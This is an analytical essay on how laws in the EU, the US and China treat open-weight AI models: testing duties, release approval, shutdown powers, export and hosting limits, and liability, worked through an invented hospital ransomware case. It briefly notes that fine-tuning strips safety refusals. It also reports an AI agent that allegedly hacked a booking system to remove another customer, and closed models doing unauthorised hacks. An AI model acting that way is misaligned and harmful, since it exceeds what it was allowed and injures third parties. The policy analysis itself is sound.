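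Evaluators can test foreign open-weight models without the developers' consent because anyone can download the weights. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 this way, but only after the weights were publicly available.

### Europe's exemption and its limits

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks, to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers from preparing these documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use, for example, doesn't qualify.

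The exemption ends when a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model (including with adversarial methods), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may try to show that its model is harmless despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof. None of these duties forbids publishing weights outright, but the duty to reduce risks could become hard to meet as open models grow more capable.

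A common estimate for training is six operations per weight for each token of text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training the Llama model took more operations than the European threshold but fewer than the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶. DeepSeek V3 has more weights, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under both thresholds, but by DeepSeek's own tests it matched or beat the Llama model on most tasks. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as developers become more efficient. The Commission can partly correct for this because it can also designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users.

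Under the European guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. This threshold exempts a clinic that adapts a model to its notes, but also nearly everybody who removes safeguards. EleutherAI's attack on its own filtered models used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, roughly 600 times below the threshold.

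Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a statute with the opposite rule, under which anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the result. This assigns responsibility to the person who made the change, but it would also make the clinic a developer. The burden on the clinic would depend on what duties developers have. Criminals would ignore either rule, so the choice matters mostly for companies and hobbyists who publish modified models under their own names.

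The AI Act applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, which the guidelines say can include uploading it to a public online library. A developer can avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding Europe in its licence. A company that still builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on those duties instead, though it may know little about how the model was trained.

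### Power to approve or block a release

Two proposals would give the American government a say in whether a model is released. Three members of the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

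Under the MONITOR Act, a licensing law, an independent organisation would assess an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

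Both bills would put much of the burden of proof on the developer. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The July version of the FRONTIER Act does the reverse. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could delay a release for about four and a half months before the government needed a new finding. For an open model, that delay would be useful if software makers used it to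 repair flaws. But the order would bind the developer and would not affect copies already in circulation.

According to the summary, developers also get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A closed provider might fix it within days by adding a filter or restricting some accounts. A developer about to publish weights would have to change the model itself, perhaps by retraining it without certain data, and might not finish before the order expired.

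An unbiased regulator would probably still refuse more open models than closed ones, because it couldn't reverse a mistaken approval. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage a month, and that releasing it would bring $500 million in benefits. If the model is closed and the regulator can stop it after one month, the expected damage is $50 million, so approval makes sense. If the weights are public and the damage continues for two years until defences catch up, the expected damage is $1.2 billion, so refusal makes sense. A less dangerous model would pass in either form.

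Whether requiring approval for open releases amounts to a ban depends on the regulator's standard. Judging only the model as shipped would be too lenient. But if the regulator judged it after determined tampering and required the danger to be negligible, the most capable open models might all fail. A middle course would be to permit a release if the remaining danger is below a fixed limit, published in advance so that developers know before an expensive training run what they may release. Nobody has yet shown how to set such a limit for biological risks.

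Delay is another difficulty. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking, people would be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones long before then.

Other proposals would strike a different balance. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September. Anthropic circulated a different draft to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’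 approach* that this draft would make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already is.

Approval requirements work less well across borders than other kinds of rules. Moonshot is unlikely to let American officials work inside its Beijing offices. The US government could forbid American companies to host an unapproved Chinese model, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing one.

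### The ability to shut a model down

The effect of a shutdown requirement on open releases depends heavily on how the law defines a shutdown. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully. Its first version defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. On the broadest reading, developers had to be able to stop copies held by strangers, which would have ended open releases of the models the bill covered.

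Lawmakers later limited the definition to the developer's own training runs and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company could then have complied by switching off its own servers, even if thousands of others kept running the same weights. But the bill would still have required developers to take reasonable care before release to prevent a model, or modified versions of it, from causing critical harm. An open developer would therefore have had to consider fine-tuning before release, even though it would not have had to stop it afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size and cost without considering how people used them.

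The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, takes a narrower approach from the start. A company is covered only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a model, or a system containing one, whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices.
- It offers the model to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year.

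Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

The bill does not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because it offers no service. The bill is harder to apply to a company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights. It requires the company to be able to "shut down such technology" and has no clause about copies held by others. This most naturally means that the company must be able to stop its own service, since the duties concern users, accounts and the running of the model. If a regulator read the requirement to include every copy, the company could never comply, and the ordinary fine alone would come to $730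 million a year.

Homeland Security would have some discretion to settle this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, taking into account "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It could then exempt open models or cover more of their developers. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence limiting the duty to systems the company controls.

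The bill doesn't require a covered company to have developed the model, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting somebody else's open model would apparently be covered. This may be the bill's most useful feature for open weights, because a large host can monitor and stop what runs on its own machines. But the revenue condition would leave out most hosts, and if a covered host obeyed an order, its customers could move to a competitor.

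The sponsors were thinking mainly of closed models. Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, said it was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act defines recalling an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or the end of its use, but does not define recalling a model. If the same definition applies to models, a developer might satisfy the Commission by removing its download page, asking hosts to do the same and warning known users. If the Commission demanded that every copy stop working, no developer of an open model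 could comply.

Neither kind of order reaches someone who keeps a private copy, and a foreign developer without a local service may ignore such an order. Orders are easier to enforce when a foreign model is on American or European servers, because the authorities can send them to the host.

### Import, export and hosting

Laws aimed at China could restrict American open releases by accident. Senator Hawley's S.321, introduced in January 2025, would forbid importing AI technology developed in China and exporting AI technology to China, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The import ban would presumably cover downloading Qwen. The export ban would affect OpenAI and Meta, because a model anyone can download is available in China. Blocking Chinese internet addresses wouldn't work for long, since someone elsewhere could send the file to China. To comply with the ban,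 an American developer would have to stop publishing weights.

Existing American export rules mostly avoid this problem because they exempt published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but left published weights alone. The Trump administration dropped that rule that May. In June 2026 it placed controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them within weeks, as Lau and colleagues describe in their July roundup. Those controls could work because Anthropic still controlled the weights.

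An import ban burdens users and imposes no duties on the foreign developer. Enforcing it requires evidence only of a model's origin, not its abilities, so it would forbid a harmless Chinese translation model and allow a dangerous European one. Origin can also be hard to establish. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen and then merges it with Llama, someone has to decide whether the result is Chinese. The disclosure rule that officials were considering in November would raise the same question with less at stake.

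Under China's draft export controls of October, developers themselves might need approval to transfer their most advanced models abroad. Publishing weights for anyone to download would almost certainly count as a transfer abroad, so a developer could openly release a model covered by the rule only if officials approved. The thresholds for computing and model size need little technical evidence, since they don't measure danger directly. The threshold based on rankings comes closer to measuring ability, but a new model has no rank until somebody tests it, so a developer might publish the weights before the rule applied.

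From an American point of view, these controls are attractive because they bind companies that Washington can't. But Beijing could drop them if it decided that popular open models served its interests better. The controls also don't cover releases inside China, and a copy of a model released there could leak abroad.

Limits on hosting leave the developer free to publish a model but make it harder to find and run. A government could forbid platforms from offering any model that had failed a safety test. Whoever ran the test would then bear the burden of proof, and the rule would apply to foreign models as soon as a domestic company hosted them.

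Hosts would need a way to recognise the model. Comparing files catches only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint. Methods for tracing modified models are unreliable for merged ones. A host could reasonably remove a known model and any close variants that others report. If the law fined hosts for every disguised copy, they might remove harmless models to be safe, or stop accepting uploads from strangers.

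### Rewards for tested releases

A government can also reward developers for safety work. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would give leading American laboratories antitrust protection if they publish capable, independently evaluated open models on a schedule. Because participation is voluntary, the arrangement can't prohibit open release, and a laboratory that wants the protection has to show that its model passed the evaluation.

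A laboratory whose model fails the evaluation can't publish it on schedule. If it then loses its protection, it has a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass. But if it keeps the protection, it can put off open releases indefinitely by submitting models that are bound to fail. The law would have to excuse an honest failure and require a safer model within a set period. It would also need to define "capable", or a laboratory could meet the schedule by releasing models that nobody wants.

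The evaluator would need tests that include tampering with the model, as any testing rule would, and a standard for passing them. An easy standard would give companies permission to cooperate while adding very little safety.

This reward is worth most to a few large companies. A university or a non-profit such as EleutherAI has little to fear from antitrust law and would benefit more from computing time, which a government could offer on the same condition. A Chinese developer would gain nothing from either. It might lose users if American companies published better models, but only people who care which model they use would switch from untested models to tested ones.

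## Who should bear the burden

Rules on testing and release apply mostly before anyone misuses a model, and they do not settle who should pay if someone later uses it to do harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), there is no legal precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a powerful open-weight model that later enables a large attack. People therefore argue from general principles of responsibility, which give different answers.

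An invented case shows where they differ. A company publishes the weights of a capable model that it has trained to refuse criminal requests. A stranger removes the refusals and uploads the altered version under a false name. A small hosting company runs that version for anyone with a payment card. A criminal uses the hosted version to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down, through a software flaw for which an update had been available for six weeks. The hospital loses $30 million, and a patient whose operation is delayed suffers a lasting injury. The police never find the criminal.

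### Five principles and one attack

Under the principle of *control*, people are responsible for the decisions that were theirs to make. Under *foreseeability*, they are responsible for harm they could have expected. Under *benefit*, whoever gains from an activity should pay for its damage, and under *ability to pay*, a loss should fall on someone who can bear it without being ruined.

The principle of *cheapest avoidance* comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The loss from an accident should therefore fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if they did nothing wrong, because this gives them a reason to avoid the next one.

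| Party | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit | Ability to pay | Cost of avoiding the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Training and release, then almost none | Could expect misuse, but not by whom | Reputation, perhaps paying customers | High for a large company, low for a non-profit | Low if a lasting safeguard exists |
| Modifier | The alteration | High | Little | Probably none | Almost nothing |
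| Host | Who uses its service and how | High if it looks at the requests | A small fee | Low | Moderate: checks and monitoring |
| Criminal user | The attack | Complete | The ransom, if anyone pays | Out of reach | Nothing |
| Hospital | Its own defences | Knows that criminals attack hospitals | None from this copy | Partial, through insurance | Low for one update |
| Public | Laws and policing | General | Free or cheap AI | High | High, but spread over everyone |

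Every principle except ability to pay favors placing the burden on the criminal, but a hospital can't collect from him if it can't find him. The person who modified the model could have avoided the harm at no cost by not uploading the altered version. But Calabresi's rule works only on people whom a court can reach and who have something to lose, and an anonymous hobbyist may meet neither condition.

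The principles conflict most over the hospital. Suppose installing the update would have cost $50,000. Considering this attack alone, the hospital may have been the cheapest avoider among the parties within reach, so it would have to bear its own loss and probably compensate the patient, who could have done nothing to prevent the harm. But Calabresi was thinking about whole categories of accidents. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and if each spent $50,000 the total would be $300 million, compared with perhaps $1 million for one safeguard in the model. However, the updates would also stop criminals who use other tools, and the safeguard might not stop anybody for long.

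Some of the disagreement disappears if we assign the burdens of work, proof and loss separately. Control is a good guide to who should do the work, since only someone with control can do it. Ability to pay matters mainly for who should bear the loss. The burden of proof could fall on whoever has the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims can't prove negligence when the design and safety decisions are locked inside a few laboratories. This is less of a problem with open models because a victim's experts could download the weights and test them, although they would still need the releaser's records to find out what it knew.

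### Giving up control

Dries Buytaert argues on dri.es that responsibility follows control. On that view, several parties would share responsibility in the hospital case. The releaser would be responsible only for what it did up to and including publication. A repository would be responsible for what it shows about a model's origin and for checking the files, and the criminal for deliberate misuse. The host's share could be large, because it could have monitored the criminal's requests.

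Buytaert compares this with road safety. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the crash that follows. The bar is more like the host than the releaser, because the releaser never sees the criminal who uses the model.

Critics can object that the releaser had control and chose to give it up. If lack of control were a full excuse, a developer could shed responsibility by publishing its weights. A competitor that kept its model private, monitored it and missed one criminal would then bear more responsibility than the developer that had made monitoring impossible. We hold someone who lights a bonfire in a dry field and goes home responsible for the fire, even though they no longer control it.

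Supporters of open release can argue that everyone who sells a tool gives up control of it, and that hardware shops don't pay for burglaries committed with their crowbars. Users also benefit when developers give up control. A hospital, for example, might run an open model so that patient records never leave the building.

Giving up control of a model doesn't excuse whoever releases it, but it isn't wrong in itself either. They should have to answer for whether the release was reasonable given what they knew or could have found out. This supports more testing before an open release than before a closed one. Partnership on AI's workshop summary includes a suggestion to hold open models to "a higher bar" because developers can do less about them after release. Buytaert accepts that publication could be the last chance to meaningfully control a model that made catastrophe much easier, though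 in July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of such a model.

### Negligence and the strength of a safeguard

The law's usual test of reasonableness is *negligence*, the failure to take the care that a sensible person would have taken. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A person owes a precaution when

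B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss. If the precaution would reduce that probability but not eliminate it, P is the size of the reduction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wave of attacks on hospitals would do $5 billion of harm, and that a $1 million safeguard would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so the releaser has a duty to add it. If people can easily undo the safeguard, it may lower the chance by only 0.01 points. The releaser would then have no duty to add it, because it would prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm.

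The two sides are equal at 0.02 percentage points. If the danger is spread evenly over five years, a safeguard that would lower the chance of an attack by 0.1 points over the whole period lowers it by only about 0.02 points if it lasts one year, and a court could decide either way. The legal duty depends on technical evidence about tampering, which isn't nearly precise enough. Researchers can measure how much fine-tuning restores a test score, but nobody can tell a judge whether a filter lowers the chance of such attacks by 0.01 or 0.1 points. A hospital that has to prove negligence may lose for that reason.

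Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that the possibility of removing safety features is "simply not a good reason" for leaving them out. Under Hand's test it can be a good reason, if removal is so easy that the feature costs more than the harm it prevents. But the test can still require a weak safeguard if it is cheap. The releaser in this example would have to add a $100,000 safeguard if it lowered the chance of harm by more than 0.002 points. The cost must also include any harm to honest users, such as security staff who can no longer use the model to test their own systems.

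If no safeguard works, a releaser can still be at fault, but only for publishing the model at all. Keeping the weights private is also a precaution, though it means losing the benefits of release. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm that would not otherwise happen, an expected harm of $100 million. Publication is reasonable if it brings $300 million in benefits but not if it brings $60 million.

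Courts also consider what other companies do. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Casper and colleagues found reports of tampering tests for only one of ten popular model families, so a company that released a model without such tests could say it had followed normal practice. Hand rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held tug owners liable for not having working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tells Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

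### The criminal in between

Even a developer that carelessly releases a model might not be liable if a criminal uses it to hack a hospital. Courts traditionally held that another person's deliberate crime ended the careless party's responsibility. American courts now generally make an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock on the front door can't simply blame the burglar. The hospital could argue that the risk of criminal hacking is why a developer should test a model's hacking ability, and that somebody was bound to remove the model's refusals.

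This gives releasers a reason not to test, because their own results could become the hospital's best evidence. Courts can reduce the problem by considering what a releaser should have known as well as what it did know. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would also require developers to keep test results and other records for at least six years, and would let a court hold missing records against them. But the required records include logs of the model's behaviour, which a releaser can't collect from other people's computers. Unless courts excused these gaps, they would penalise releasers simply for publishing.

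The releaser could also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another model. If several equally capable models were available, the hospital may struggle to show that this release made a difference. This is the moving baseline problem again, and because every releaser could make the same argument, victims could lose every time.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Exceptions include cases where a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and this led to the harm, or where a dealer supplied someone who was obviously likely to misuse the weapon. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the Act to reject Mexico's lawsuit over guns that traffickers had supplied to drug cartels. A similar law for AI would probably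 protect whoever released the model, leaving the hospital and patient with a claim against a criminal nobody can find.

In one respect AI developers have a better case for protection than gun makers, because most uses of a general-purpose model have nothing to do with violence or crime. But gun dealers need a federal licence, and must check buyers' backgrounds and keep records of sales, while nobody does this for people who download weights. A single model, unlike a gun, could also be used to attack a hundred hospitals at once. The law protecting gun makers was a political decision, made after several cities had sued the industry, and it shows that a legislature can protect the makers of a dangerous product without showing that it should.

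Some politicians have proposed protecting AI developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. The RISE Act was introduced in the Senate in June 2025, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. VentureBeat explains that it would give developers immunity from civil suits if they met disclosure rules, including publishing a model card. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit liability for disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have to show that it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

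Disclosure would be more useful to the public if it covered what a model can do after tampering, but it wouldn't compensate victims. The Illinois conditions also appear to excuse ordinary negligence, so a releaser that carelessly left out the $1 million safeguard might be protected even though Hand's test required it.

### Strict liability for a free product

Under *strict liability*, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts apply it to a few activities, such as blasting, that are dangerous even when done carefully. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful, so that change would probably require a new statute.

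The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, would impose strict liability on developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would apply to disasters that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or derivative within five years. Independent hosts, deployers and users would be exempt, though other laws would still apply to them.

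In the hospital case, the outcome would depend on whether shutting down one hospital counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If it did, the releaser could have to pay for everything, and the host that took the criminal's money would owe nothing under this law. Otherwise, the hospital would again have to prove negligence.

Strict liability affects free products more than paid ones. A company that sells access to a closed model can add the expected cost of harm to its price, but a releaser charges nothing for the weights, and most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release is worth $300 million to the public and $20 million to the releaser, and causes $50 million of expected harm. The release is good for society, but a releaser that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $30 million and would keep the weights private.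 Under a negligence rule, it could publish if it took the required precautions. Reason reported a similar prediction from critics of California's SB 1047, who thought developers would keep their models closed if held liable for other people's modifications and misuse.

But strict liability can also prevent bad releases that negligence law would let through. Judges are used to deciding how carefully somebody did something, and are more reluctant to decide whether it was worth doing. If the expected harm in the example were $400 million, a releaser under strict liability would have a strong reason to keep the weights private, and no court would have to weigh the benefits of the release. A commentary on SB 1047 from LawAI, a legal research group, favours liability even when nobody can prove a specific danger was foreseeable, because this would put the burden on the laboratories, which best understand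 the risks.

Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the model bill does, is a reasonable compromise because it spares developers from paying for every fraud committed with their models. A government could also subsidise useful releases, so that developers receive more of the benefit as well as paying for the harm.

### Europe's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. The injured person still has to prove the case, but the new rules make this easier, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that companies put on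 the market after that date, so it doesn't cover weights published earlier, such as Kimi K3's.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository isn't commercial in itself. The exclusion would normally protect a non-profit such as EleutherAI, or a hobbyist who shares a modified model. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker claim to the exclusion, because supplying something for free can still be commercial. A company that builds excluded software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

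It is also uncertain whether an open-weight model counts as open-source software if its training code and data remain private. A comparison by Interoperable Europe shows that the directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, whereas the exemption in the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions weights.

The hospital could not recover its $30 million under this directive, which compensates only people and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The patient could claim for the injury, but would have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive covers some foreseeable misuse, but its examples are inattentive machine operators and children, whose misuse is very different from a deliberate attack. The patient might have a better claim against the maker of the hospital's vulnerable software, since weak cybersecurity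 can also make a product defective, though that company would point out that it had issued an update.

### American liability bills

The American bills differ over whether the releaser, the modifier or the host should pay. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that the act could make developers liable for a defective design if a reasonable alternative was feasible. The hospital would therefore need evidence that a better safeguard existed, which raises the problem of tampering again.

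Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act*, deployers would be liable for intentional misuse or for substantial changes that the developer hadn't authorised. Otherwise, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach. A small host that counted as a deployer would therefore be safer running a model from a rich American company than one from a bankrupt or unreachable developer, which would give hosts a reason to care whose models they run. The bill also has a section on registering agents for foreign providers, which could help victims sue them.

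Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a model or intentionally misuse it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That is fair to the company that released the model, but it doesn't help the hospital if whoever modified the model is anonymous.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would keep the releaser responsible for changes that it knew or should have known the release would make possible, which clearly include removing refusals. The host could also be liable if the model was defective and the host's own conduct contributed to the harm. Liability would be *joint and several*, so the hospital could collect the whole sum from any liable party, who could then seek contributions from the others. The releaser might have to pay all $30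 million even if the court thought the host was 80% to blame.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether people could monitor and stop it, and whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against fine-tuning. The court would also have to take the state of the art into account, but complying with it would not always be a defence. If a court gave much weight to the ability to stop every copy, it could find almost any open release defective.

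Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". That description fits the break-in at Hugging Face and an Australian case that Axios describes. A user asked an AI agent to get into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

In the hospital case, the model did what its user wanted. If "unintended" refers to the user's intentions, the releaser would not be liable under this provision. If it refers to the developer's intentions, the releaser might be liable for nearly every crime committed with its model, which would bring the rule close to strict liability. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the Act would include civil penalties, but a penalty paid to the government wouldn't compensate the hospital.

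### Losses nobody can pay

Liability gives a company no financial reason to care about losses beyond what it can pay. Suppose the releaser in the negligence example has only $200 million. Lowering the chance of the $5 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points would save it an expected $200,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 million on the safeguard, even though that would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Strict liability doesn't change this, because the company still can't pay more than it has.

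A law could require releasers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. But they have little claims history, and a releaser can't tell them how people use its model. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, and one model could help criminals attack many hospitals in the same week. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks, because losses on that scale could threaten the market.

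The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability partly because the losses from a failure could be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. They might be too large for the developer as well. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must insure their plants, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a common pool. The insurance and the pool together now provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

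A similar pool for AI could pay the hospital without waiting for the police to find the criminal. But reactor operators are few and licensed, and they earn money by selling electricity, while whoever releases a model may earn nothing from it or be based abroad. A levy on large hosts and cloud companies would be easier to collect and would raise money from more of those who benefit. People who run models on their own machines would still pay nothing, unless the government also used taxes to fund the pool.

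A publicly funded pool is a defensible way to cover losses like the hospital's, because the public gets much of the benefit of free models. But if the releaser, the host and the hospital all expected the public to pay, they would have less reason to take precautions, so the pool should be able to recover money from anyone who was negligent. No pool would be large enough for a pandemic that killed millions, and payments couldn't compensate the dead, so the threat of having to pay afterwards can't replace safety work before a release that could lead to such a disaster.
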